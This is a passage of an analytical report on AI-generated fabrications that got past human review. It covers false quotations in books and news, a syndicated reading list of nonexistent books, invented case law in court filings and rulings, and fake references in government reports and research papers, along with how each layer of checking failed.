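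Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, published in May 2026, went through far more editing than a news story. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, counts five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, yet 26 faulty quotations remained. Dead links and quotations with no source had been easy to catch, but some errors that "read cleanly" survived. Rosenbaum believes that AI altered some of the quotations while he was editing. If so, false quotations can also arise when AI changes the words inside existing quotation marks. The explanation is convenient for him and he offers little evidence for it, but he accepts responsibility for missing the errors.

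The news site CNET published 77 short financial explainers that began as AI drafts. Editors outlined each one, then expanded and edited the draft. After somebody pointed out errors in one explainer, CNET audited the rest and issued corrections on 41 in January 2023. Most of the errors were apparently minor, and the AI tool is now old, but the errors remained even though editors had worked on every draft.

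Reviewers who know the subject can also miss problems. In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee published an AI rewrite of its own reporting on sexual assault allegations against a politician. According to CJR, one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women, and the reporters behind the original story missed the error when they reviewed the rewrite, as their employer, McClatchy, requires. The sentence was changed soon afterwards. McClatchy says an editor changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses it referred to.

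To detect a false quotation, an editor has to compare it with its source, but editors at news outlets usually leave that to the reporter. Even Kyle Orland, who shared the byline at Ars Technica, evidently did not catch the error. Edwards said Orland had no part in it.

### The supplement that nobody edited

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer distributed *Heat Index*, a guide to summer activities. Ten of the 15 books on its summer reading list did not exist. The authors were mostly real and well known, which made the titles plausible. One of the invented books was *Nightshade Market*, supposedly a new novel by Min Jin Lee about Seoul's underground economy.

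Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, used AI to help compile the summer reading list and did not check the result. He was working for King Features, a syndicator that sells the same comics, columns and features to many newspapers. King Features said that it strictly forbids AI-made content and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of AI. Somebody there still had to read what he delivered, but Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, found it unclear who was responsible for editing it.

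The Sun-Times newsroom never handled the guide. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that the circulation department made the deal with King Features to save money. Melissa Bell, who runs the paper's parent company, Chicago Public Media, approved it quickly and later listed her quick approval among five human mistakes behind the affair. The department trusted King Features to edit to the same standard as the company's own newsrooms, so the 64 pages went into the Sunday paper without an editor reading them or a label saying they came from outside. The Inquirer's publisher likewise said its newsroom had no part in the guide.

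Neither newspaper caught the false titles because no editor at either one had the job of reading them. King Features' prohibition only restricted what writers could do, so it did not replace that review.

The Inquirer distributed the guide on May 15 and the Sun-Times on May 18. On the evening of May 19, a book blogger known as Tina TBR posted a photo of the list on Instagram and pointed out that many of the titles were fake. The list had gone unchallenged for four days in Philadelphia and one in Chicago. The Sun-Times missed her post. One of her followers put the photo on Bluesky at 6:04 the next morning, and at 8:44 an executive alerted Bell, who at first thought the photo was an AI-generated joke. Nine days later, Sun-Times staff reported further errors in other parts of the guide.

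Both papers removed the supplement from their digital editions, and King Features dropped Buscaglia. The Sun-Times now requires licensed material to state where it comes from and not to look like the newsroom's own work, and a new standards team reviews it with newsroom editors. This goes further than most of the outlets' changes because it adds a review step where there was none. The Inquirer's editor said only that the paper was looking for ways to vet supplements better.

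### How hard each error is to catch

A chatbot's remark is the easiest error to catch, because reading the text is enough, and a program could search for the stock phrases. Catching the false books required outside information, since Min Jin Lee could have written a novel set in Seoul, but anyone could have looked up 15 titles in a few minutes.

How much effort it takes to check a quotation depends on the source. An editor could have searched Shambaugh's blog for the suspect sentence in seconds. The article gave only the month of Poilievre's speech, so Iris had to look at several speeches before she could say that she hadn't found the remark. A quotation from an unpublished interview can be checked only against the reporter's recording or notes, or with the person who gave the interview. Rosenbaum texted the journalist Kara Swisher to confirm her quotation for the new edition.

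It is often quicker to ask the writer where a quotation came from. The inquiry into Rosenbaum's book began five days after publication, when a New York Times reporter asked for the source of a single quotation. An editor could have asked earlier. If the source is available as text, software can do some of the work of checking the quotation against it.

The public is also most likely to report the visible errors. Anyone can recognize a chatbot's offer in a newspaper, but a false quotation is normally discovered only if somebody looks for the original or the person quoted objects. Shambaugh objected within hours. The researchers quoted in Berlingske did not exist, so there was nobody to object, and a politician may not mind an invented quotation that is close to his views. A much smaller share of false quotations than of chatbot remarks has therefore probably been discovered.

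No one knows how much smaller. Van den Bos found suspect quotations in more than a quarter of Vandermeersch's posts, but he already suspected AI errors in one of them when he contacted the Columbia Journalism Review. The reviews at Ars Technica and Berlingske found no further cases.

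## Invented authorities in court filings and court orders

Courts around the world have dealt with invented material in more than 2,300 cases, and some of it has ended up in rulings. Invented citations should be easier to catch than a false quotation in a newspaper, which can survive because nobody has both the means and a reason to look for the original. A legal citation tells the reader where to find the decision, so anyone with a legal database can check it in minutes, and the opposing side has a reason to.

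### Who should look up a citation

Lawyers call the decisions, statutes and scholarly works they rely on authorities. To confirm an authority, somebody has to do a cite check, which means opening the source to make sure it exists, any quotation matches, and it supports the claim.

The drafter should check the citations first, followed by the lawyer who signs the document. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have support in existing law or make a serious case for changing it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's review of recent cases, *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held in March 2026 that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified".

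A lawyer from another state often needs a local co-counsel, who also signs the filing and shares responsibility for it. Either lawyer can keep an invented case out of the filing. Once it is filed, the opposing lawyers can look up the case, and so can the judge and law clerk before they rely on it in an order. If they all miss it, an appeals court may still find it, but only if somebody appeals.

Anyone who looks up an invented case will almost certainly find that it doesn't exist. So when one gets past five or six people, most likely none of them looked it up. A real case with a false description is harder to catch, because someone has to read the decision, not just find it.

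### From *Mata v. Avianca* to 2,334 cases

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York. Two lawyers representing a client in an injury suit against an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" a reference to the wording of Rule 11.

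Charlotin's database of such decisions includes a few slightly older ones, such as an Australian appeal from May 2023 by a man who represented himself. The database held 2,184 decisions by October 10, 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it held 2,334 by November 23.

Each of the 2,334 entries is a decision, which may concern dozens of false citations. Charlotin includes decisions in which the judge only gave a warning or asked for an explanation. Among the 587 US entries that involve lawyers, Vaquill found just 116 that record a professional sanction. Charlotin leaves out decisions that mention AI only in passing, and his coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

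The number of cases seems to be falling in 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

Part of this decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 decisions between October 10 and November 23, but it lists only 117 for the fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the additions must belong to earlier periods. Judges can also take months to rule on a bad brief, so a change in what lawyers file shows up late in the database.

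The errors may also be changing into a kind that people catch less often. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reports that fabricated citations were the most common type in the database up to December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. But *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. If models now attach invented quotations to real cases, a quick search for the case will no longer expose the error, and the database's count could fall faster than the actual number of errors.

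Vaquill counted 885 US entries in the database (59%) involving people who represented themselves and 587 (39%) involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and there were 361 in 2026 by October 12.

Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, found 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and March 10, 2026 that flagged nonexistent cases. In 87 of them (78%), people representing themselves had submitted the cases. The decisions mention at least 211 nonexistent cases, but the true number is probably higher because in 54 decisions the judge didn't identify the citations. Britain has fewer known cases. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 by late October, including suspected ones.

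Nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI, so we can't conclude from these shares that lawyers are more careful. But people without a lawyer do have fewer checks. The person who drafts the filing is also the only one who signs it, and as Macintosh Zheng points out, someone with no legal training has no reason to suspect that the cases in a confidently worded, well-formatted list might not exist.

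Lawyers have less of an excuse, but some may trust a product because it is made for their profession. ChatGPT is the tool named most often in the US entries for lawyers, but Vaquill also found 30 to 40 entries that name tools sold to lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research showing that legal research tools that look up documents before answering still make things up at rates of 17% to 33%.

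Charlotin and Macintosh Zheng disagree about how serious the problem is. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered", while Macintosh Zheng, who is building a citation checker, calls the problem systemic. Their counts can't show who is right, because both leave out false citations that no court noticed. But individual decisions often record in detail who had a chance to look up an invented case and didn't.

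### Signatures without a cite check

*Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a sanctions order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, concerns lawyers on both sides who cited cases that did not exist, four in the city's papers and two in Withers's. Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the city over legal fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the papers and a local lawyer whose signature also appeared on them.

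Withers's lawyer, Kathleen Wilson, had used First Drafts, an AI program that writes legal documents. She told the court she hadn't known AI could invent cases, but Judge Sharion Aycock did not believe her.

Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, had used a research tool made for the states where her firm usually works, which did not include Mississippi. This was the only Mississippi case she had ever had. Her firm's policy required its lawyers to verify the tool's output, but Williams, a partner, ignored the policy.

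The local lawyers didn't know that their colleagues were using AI. Shauncey Hunter Ridgeway discussed the substance of the drafts with Wilson but never reviewed the citations. Mark McClinton had let Williams put his signature on earlier papers that he hadn't read, and he didn't know she was filing these new ones. He admitted that he could have read them when the court's system notified him of the filing.

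Neither side caught the other's invented citations. Wilson responded to a city brief that cited an invented 1971 decision and evidently did not look the decision up. The court discovered the fakes when it tried to find the cases, and all four lawyers first learned of the ones in their own filings from its order of December 10, 2025.

So each invented case got past four lawyers before the court checked. If each lawyer had looked up half of the citations, chosen at random, an invented case would have had about a 6% chance of getting past all four (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

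Aycock removed all four from the case in June 2026. She fined the drafters $3,500 and $2,500 and the local lawyers $1,000 each, and she barred the drafters from her court for two years. The clients also suffered, because she had already canceled the March trial and they now had to find new lawyers. It is unclear whether such penalties deter anyone. In March 2026, two months after apologizing to Aycock in person, Wilson filed two documents with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case.

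In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers over a brief with AI-generated authorities but did not sanction the local counsel. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that all three had broken professional conduct rules. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

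The leniency is understandable, since a lawyer who gets a brief just before the deadline can't open every case in it. But then the signature adds nothing to the other lawyers' work. McClinton failed because he had agreed not to read, and the Delaware lawyer failed because he had no time. Finishing the draft earlier would solve only the Delaware lawyer's problem.

Having more lawyers sign a filing doesn't necessarily keep errors out. Mayer Brown describes a Kansas case in which the court sanctioned all five lawyers of record because two briefs contained at least eleven errors from unverified AI output. In a California case, the court sanctioned a supervising partner who hadn't read a brief that an associate prepared with an AI research tool. Each lawyer may have been relying on a colleague to check the work.

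### A prosecutor's draft becomes a judge's order

Judges often ask one side's lawyer, usually the winner's, to write a proposed order, a draft ruling that the judge can edit and sign. This saves the court time, but it means that an advocate writes the draft and the judge is the main person who can catch an error in it.

In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia dealt with a seriously flawed proposed order. Payne had been sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for murdering and falsely imprisoning Kenneth Herring and for having a firearm during a felony. She asked the trial court for a new trial, and Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, opposed the request.

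Leslie drafted her briefs with AI software and did not verify the citations. The district attorney's name was also on the briefs, but there is no sign that anyone else in the office looked up the cases. Payne's lawyers could also have looked them up, but the justices mention no objection from them at this stage.

Leslie then used AI to draft the proposed order, again without verifying the citations. On September 12, 2025, the trial judge denied the request for a new trial in an order that Leslie had largely prepared. Nine of its citations were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. The judge did not catch the errors before issuing the order, and neither did any staff who checked it.

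The order cited the same cases as the prosecution's briefs, so comparing the two would not have shown the judge that the cases were false. The judge had to check an outside source, such as a legal database, to find that out.

Payne appealed. Leslie's December 2025 brief to the Supreme Court of Georgia again contained bad citations, and she later withdrew nine of the authorities it cited. By then, she had given two courts papers that no one had properly checked.

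The appeal court finally checked the citations. At the oral argument on March 18, 2026, a justice asked Leslie whether the false citations had been in the version of the order she submitted. "No, your honor, I do not believe so," she answered, adding that her draft had been revised. The court pointed out that her own briefs cited the same cases. Two days later, it ordered her to explain how the citations had got into the order.

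On March 27, Leslie acknowledged that she had used AI for the briefs and the proposed order and had not verified what it produced. She also identified twelve more cases in her trial court briefs that did not support her points. One of them, which apparently didn't exist, was also in the judge's order. The justices then found another misused case in both the briefs and the order that Leslie had not listed, even though her career was at stake. That case was real but falsely described, an error that takes longer to check for than an invented case. These two cases raised the count of bad citations in the order from nine to at least eleven.

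On May 5, the court suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months and required her to take 12 extra hours of legal training, including on the proper use of AI, before she could ask to return. It admonished her and the district attorney's office. It also threw out the trial judge's order and instructed the trial court to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared. The court urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully because a lawyer may have used AI to write them.

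Justice LaGrua, joined by Justice Colvin, agreed with the rest but would not have admonished the district attorney. LaGrua wrote that the district attorney is ultimately responsible for her staff but must be able to rely on them to do their work honestly and well. The district attorney had also apologized, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies, which LaGrua considered sufficient. The majority answered that it had admonished the office, not the district attorney personally, because Leslie had filed the papers on the office's behalf.

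LaGrua has a point about blame, since the head of a prosecutors' office can't reread every brief. But if the district attorney simply relied on Leslie, her own name on the briefs was not a second check, and nobody should have counted it as one. According to the majority, the district attorney planned to expand her office's internet and social media policies to cover AI, but that may do little unless somebody other than the drafter also looks up the cited cases.

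### Two early drafts on federal dockets

Leslie's draft reached a judge who was supposed to check it. In 2025, the chambers of federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate posted early drafts that had not gone to a judge for checking. Both judges gave the details in letters to the head of the federal courts' administrative office that October.

Neals's case was a securities lawsuit involving the drug company CorMedix. A law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research and told nobody. Neals had forbidden such use, but only verbally, and the intern's school also had a strict policy against it. A draft opinion containing the results of that research went onto the docket, the court's official list of documents in a case, on June 30, 2025. Lawyers for the defendants sent a letter on July 22 pointing out mistakes, and Neals then withdrew the opinion, which had been public for about three weeks.

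In the Mississippi case, which the Jackson Federation of Teachers and others brought, a law clerk used Perplexity to compile public information from the docket. According to Wingate, the defendants asked the court to clarify or correct the resulting temporary restraining order, and the court replaced it on July 23, three days after posting it.

Both chambers normally put a draft through several levels of review, and both used cite-checking software. The software itself contains AI, so the judges had told their law clerks to verify its results. These checks didn't catch the errors because somebody posted the draft before the review. The defendants' lawyers caught them, which they could do only after the court had released the document.

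The letters are almost the only evidence for this account. They are dated a day apart and describe the central mistake in identical words: "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." Somebody may have helped both judges with the wording, so the letters are a little less convincing as independent accounts. Neither judge explains who posted the file or how that person chose the wrong one.

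Lawyers may also be tempted to blame errors on filing the wrong draft. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal prosecutor who filed a document with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. When the court demanded an answer, he said he had filed a draft by mistake and did not mention that the errors came from an AI tool. The Justice Department's office for professional misconduct found that he had knowingly violated his duty to be candid with the court.

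Neals and Wingate are more believable than that prosecutor, partly because they disclosed the AI use and accepted that their own procedures had failed. Neals also acknowledged in a footnote to his final opinion that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft. But issuing the wrong version explains only the filing error, not the AI error. Somebody in each chambers had put unverified AI output into a draft opinion, and the judges were relying on later checks to find it.

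The two judges chose different remedies. Neals replaced his verbal ban on generative AI with a written one for all clerks and interns. He also strengthened his review procedure but gave no details. A written rule makes clear what he allows, but it might not have stopped this intern, who was already breaking the school's rule.

In addition to the second law clerk's review, Wingate's staff now print every cited case from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft. A clerk who tries to print an invented case will discover that Westlaw doesn't have it. The printouts might also help prevent staff from posting the wrong file, since anyone who checks for them can see that a draft without them is unfinished.

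But the printouts would not have caught the best-known errors in Wingate's own order, which concerned parties and declarations rather than precedents. To catch those, the second clerk has to compare the draft with the documents in the case. Neither judge mentions changing the last step, for example by requiring whoever posts a ruling to confirm that it is the version the judge approved.

### An arbitrator's unchecked additions

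An arbitrator, a private person whom the parties choose to decide their dispute instead of a court, may have no law clerk or second reader. Michel Jeanniot was the sole arbitrator of a clinic's claim for 1,225,000 Canadian dollars from a public health authority in Québec. He dismissed the claim on August 8, 2025, after the authority argued that the clinic had missed a 90-day deadline. Mayer Brown reports that every legal source in his decision was invented: three court decisions, an earlier arbitration award, and an article supposedly by a law professor.

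Jeanniot told the trade publication *Global Arbitration Review* that he had written the decision himself and reached his own conclusions before asking a legal AI tool for additional authorities. He said he didn't verify them because he trusted the service.

If this is accurate, the AI only added to a decision it had not drafted, but its additions still went out unchecked, like a chatbot's late edits to a finished news story. When an author adds AI output to a carefully considered document at the end, the document can become a draft again, though it may not feel like one. Jeanniot had read his own reasoning and may have felt that the difficult part was over.

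In November 2025, the losing side asked a court to annul the decision. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled it on April 22, 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), and gave the parties 60 days to appoint a new arbitrator. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator, Jeanniot, had probably delegated his decision-making to AI, which an arbitrator may not do.

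This conclusion conflicts with Jeanniot's account, and invented citations alone can't establish when he used the tool. But the invented citations were the only legal authorities behind the decision, so a reader couldn't tell whether he had decided first and added false support later or had let the software decide. He could perhaps have shown which happened with a saved earlier draft.

### Whether correct law excuses a false citation

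Several of these people argued in their defense that the false material did not affect the substance. Williams told the Mississippi court that her statements of law were correct even though the cases did not exist. Wingate wrote that the mistakes in his order were not in its core legal reasoning, and Jeanniot insisted that his reasoning was his own.

Aycock gave Williams no credit for this, and quoted an Alabama federal court that had called the same outcome in another case a "stroke of pure luck." That court worried that leniency would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of the law to skip the checking. This seems right as a judgment on the lawyer, because Williams hadn't looked up the cases and would have filed a false statement of law just as readily.

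Deciding what should happen to a ruling is harder. Sheehan noted that a decision might stand if AI played only a minor part, and annulled Jeanniot's because the invented sources were central to it. English arbitration law may be stricter with the losing side. According to Mayer Brown, the losing party must show that the tribunal might well have decided differently, and a party that could have discovered an opponent's fake citation with reasonable diligence may lose the right to complain about it later. During an arbitration, lawyers would therefore have a strong reason to look up the other side's cases, which neither side did in Mississippi.

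Clients can suffer serious harm when their own lawyer is at fault. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an entire appeal because the briefs contained so many hallucinations that they left the court with "nothing to review".

In Payne's case, the prosecutor's errors harmed the other side. The Supreme Court of Georgia threw out the trial judge's order because of the citations and did not decide whether the judge had been right to deny her a new trial, so she had to wait for a new ruling.

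## Invented references in official reports and research papers

When a court filing cites an invented case, the opposing side has a reason to look it up. Government reports and research papers usually have no opposing side, but more people approve them before publication. A draft policy may pass through a department, a minister and the Cabinet, and a journal article goes through editors and reviewers. Invented references have got past all of them. For research papers, there are estimates of how often this happens.

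### South Africa's draft AI policy

By February 2026, South Africa's draft national AI policy had entered the Cabinet's approval process, according to Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026). TechCentral (2026) reports that the Cabinet approved it on March 25. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, published it for comment in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, on April 10.

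The draft had 86 pages and 67 references. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that an organization called Article One wrote to Malatsi about problems with the draft on April 24, and that the news site News24 reported the next day that at least six of the references were fictitious. TechCentral reports that the editors of three journals told News24 they had never published the articles in question. Malatsi withdrew the draft on April 26. The official notice of withdrawal, quoted in ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), came out on June 12, two days after the deadline for public comments.

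One of the invented references was "Müller Schmidt 2024" in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*. The draft used it to justify its category of high-risk AI, among other things. Daily Maverick points out that the journal is real and that scholars named Schmidt exist. The reference therefore mixes real and made-up details, as GPT-4.1's invented references did in Niimi's experiment.

UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) quotes a passage in which the department had described the document as a "work-in-progress". It was still an escape, because the government published references that nobody had verified. Readers knew that the proposals might change, but they had no warning that some of the sources might not exist. Malatsi later said that drafts sometimes carry a disclaimer about unverified references, and that this one had none.

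Members of Parliament questioned Malatsi and his officials on May 26. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the department's director-general, said two suspended officials had admitted using ChatGPT to edit the document without telling anyone. But she traced the references to a document from Chile, which staff had translated from Spanish and used as background material. When the committee's chair asked whether the fictitious references had come from that document, Jordan-Dyani did not confirm it because the investigation was still under way.

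Some of the references probably did not come from the Chilean document. One of the three journals whose editors denied publishing the articles was the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, which somebody writing about AI policy in Chile would have little reason to cite. ChatGPT may have added references during the editing, or the officials may have used it for more than editing. Either way, whoever compiled the reference list did not open every source on it.

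### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automatically penalizes jobseekers. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with legislation and policy, according to a document from the Australian Department of Finance. The contract was worth A$440,000, about US$290,000. DEWR published the 237-page report in July 2025.

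Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found that the Deloitte report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside Crawford's field, so he concluded at once that it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The report also cited academic papers that did not exist and contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. The *Australian Financial Review* published Rudge's findings in late August.

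DEWR posted a corrected version on October 3. Deloitte had removed the fabricated quotation and nonexistent references, and disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI system, to prepare the report. The firm repaid A$97,587, or 22% of the contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, wanted it to repay everything. Deloitte (2025) apologized to the department in a letter on October 14.

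DEWR replaced the corrected version of its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) on February 3, 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to the accompanying notice.

### What each layer of approval was checking

According to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, Malatsi said his ministry gave the department "very, very robust" feedback on the South African draft from the first version onward. This feedback was evidently about the proposals. According to ITWeb, he told Parliament that the document's substance had raised no red flags about AI use, and that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference".

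The Cabinet had to decide whether the policy was ready for public comment, and ministers are unlikely to look up journal articles for that decision. Everyone above the drafters could assume that somebody else had checked the references. The policy needed approval at several levels, but the people at each level were almost certain to miss invented references.

A spot check would have taken an afternoon at most and would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. A reviewer who looked up 10 of the 67 references at random would have had about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the six known fakes. With 20 references, the chance would have been 89%.

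DEWR staff knew their own system and could judge much of what Deloitte wrote about it, but the department's acceptance of the report is a weak check on the footnotes, because a department pays for an independent review partly to avoid doing the work itself. The Finance Department admitted at a Senate hearing that it had learned of the errors from the media. SightsIn Plus' *Deloitte to refund Australian government over AI errors* reports that human experts at Deloitte had reviewed the final document. If so, they didn't look up enough of the sources.

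Outsiders exposed the problem in both countries. Rudge recognized a false book because he knew the supposed author's work, whereas News24 got confirmation from journal editors, which doesn't require knowing the field.

Within a week of the policy's withdrawal, South Africa's home affairs department suspended two officials because the reference list in its white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugee protection contained AI hallucinations. The Cabinet had approved that document too, which suggests that the problem is in how South African departments prepare documents, not just in one team. Malatsi admitted that his department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

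His department has since appointed seven outside experts to review the new draft, including its evidence and references. This adds the check that was missing, though officials will still write the text. Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the new draft is now due before the Cabinet by March 2027, and that the public can comment only after that. In November the officials rewriting it told members of Parliament that they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026).

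### Counting invented references in research papers

These two cases don't show how common invented references are in official reports, and nobody has audited a large collection of such reports. Research papers are easier to audit, since most of what they cite is in a few large databases. The biggest audit so far, by Zhao and colleagues, covers 111 million references from four archives.

They first extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic work. They counted a sufficiently similar title as a match, which matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were not academic references, or the software had extracted their titles badly. The team used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove the nonacademic ones, which left 2.33% unmatched. Better title extraction and a second search reduced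 this to 1.54%.

Finally, the team looked up the remaining titles on Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if there was a clearly matching record there, or if several papers cited a work with the same title. The second rule helps avoid rejecting real, obscure works, but it also lets through invented titles that several papers have already cited.

Some real references still fail all of these steps, so the team counts only the excess over the pre-chatbot baseline. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The excess appeared in 2023 and grew fastest from mid-2024.

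By August 2025 the estimates for the four archives were as follows.

| Archive | Contents | Invented references, as a share of all references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
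| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed journal articles, mostly biomedical | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate of invented references, but almost two-thirds of the total are in PubMed Central because it is so large. Most invented references are therefore in peer-reviewed articles. The estimate for PubMed Central comes from a 10% sample of its papers.

The total of 146,932 for 2025 is partly a projection. The team assumed that the trends up to August would continue until the end of the year.

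Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. The increase therefore seems to come mainly from many authors accepting a model's suggested references without opening all of them, rather than from a few people posting papers full of fakes.

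Less experienced authors cite invented references more often. On arXiv, senior authors on papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers. Invented references were also more common in papers by single authors and small teams, perhaps because fewer people could notice a strange title.

### How many get past moderators and reviewers

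Zhao and colleagues also measured how well two existing checks stop invented references. The first is at arXiv, where moderators screen submissions with the help of software. The team had access to 30,981 rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones.

Moderators stop some invented references without looking for them, because the manuscripts that contain them tend to have other faults. But 78.8% of the invented references were in manuscripts that passed moderation.

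The second check is everything that happens to a preprint before a journal publishes it, including peer review and copyediting. The team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references.

The 85.3% figure covers only preprints that a journal eventually published. It excludes any paper that was rejected because a reviewer found a fake reference and that no other journal accepted, so journals may stop more than 14.7% of invented references. But authors, rather than reviewers or editors, may have corrected some of that 14.7%.

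The two rates come from separate archives with different kinds of papers, and nobody has measured whether the two checks are independent. Multiplying the rates gives 67% for a paper that passes through both arXiv and a journal, but that estimate may therefore be wrong.

More prestigious journals do only slightly better. In PubMed Central, the rate of invented references was clearly lower in the 10% of journals with the highest impact and clearly higher in the 10% with the lowest. Among the rest, it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

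*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports a median of 39 references per paper at language-technology conferences. If one of the 39 is fake, a reviewer who looks up ten at random has only a 26% chance of finding it. A spot check would probably have exposed the South African policy, but it would usually miss a single fake in a list this long, so somebody has to check every reference, most likely with software.

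Once published, invented references can also make later checks less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar for works that seem to exist only in other papers' reference lists. Someone who searches for such a title will find an entry and may take it as confirmation that the work exists.

### Why the counts differ

Two other counts gave different rates. Topaz and colleagues (2026) found invented references in one biomedical paper in 277, or 0.36%, by early 2026. Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025, and found 295 with at least one invented reference, only 20 of them from 2024. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP, the last of the three conferences.

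These two studies count papers, while the percentages in the table are shares of references. A paper has dozens of references, so the share of papers with at least one fake can be much higher than the share of references that are fake. Zhao and colleagues also looked at papers and found that the share with at least one invented reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the archive.

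But this doesn't explain the whole gap in biomedicine. Papers in the PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so if 0.27% of those are invented, 277 papers would contain about 38 invented references. For only one of the 277 papers to be affected, it would have to contain all 38, but Zhao and colleagues found a few fakes each in many papers. The two studies must therefore differ in what they count as a fake or in which papers they cover.

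Zhao and colleagues count every unmatched reference above the old baseline, whatever the cause. If researchers now cite more reports and other works that the databases cover poorly, some of the excess is not due to AI. But the team has evidence that AI causes much of the excess. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same is true of individual papers. The team considers its estimate conservative because it counts only invented titles and tolerates spelling and formatting errors.

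Researchers who name particular papers have to be more careful, since a mistake would falsely accuse someone. Sakai and colleagues first used software to select references that mentioned arXiv or a conference in their field and whose titles matched nothing in several databases. This gave them 4,104 suspicious references in 2,950 papers. They then checked these by hand, and stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one fake in it.

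Only a tenth of the suspicious papers contained an invented reference. Many of the others were flagged because the software had misread a title. Among papers with a single suspicious reference, 5% contained a fake, compared with 77% of those with four or more.

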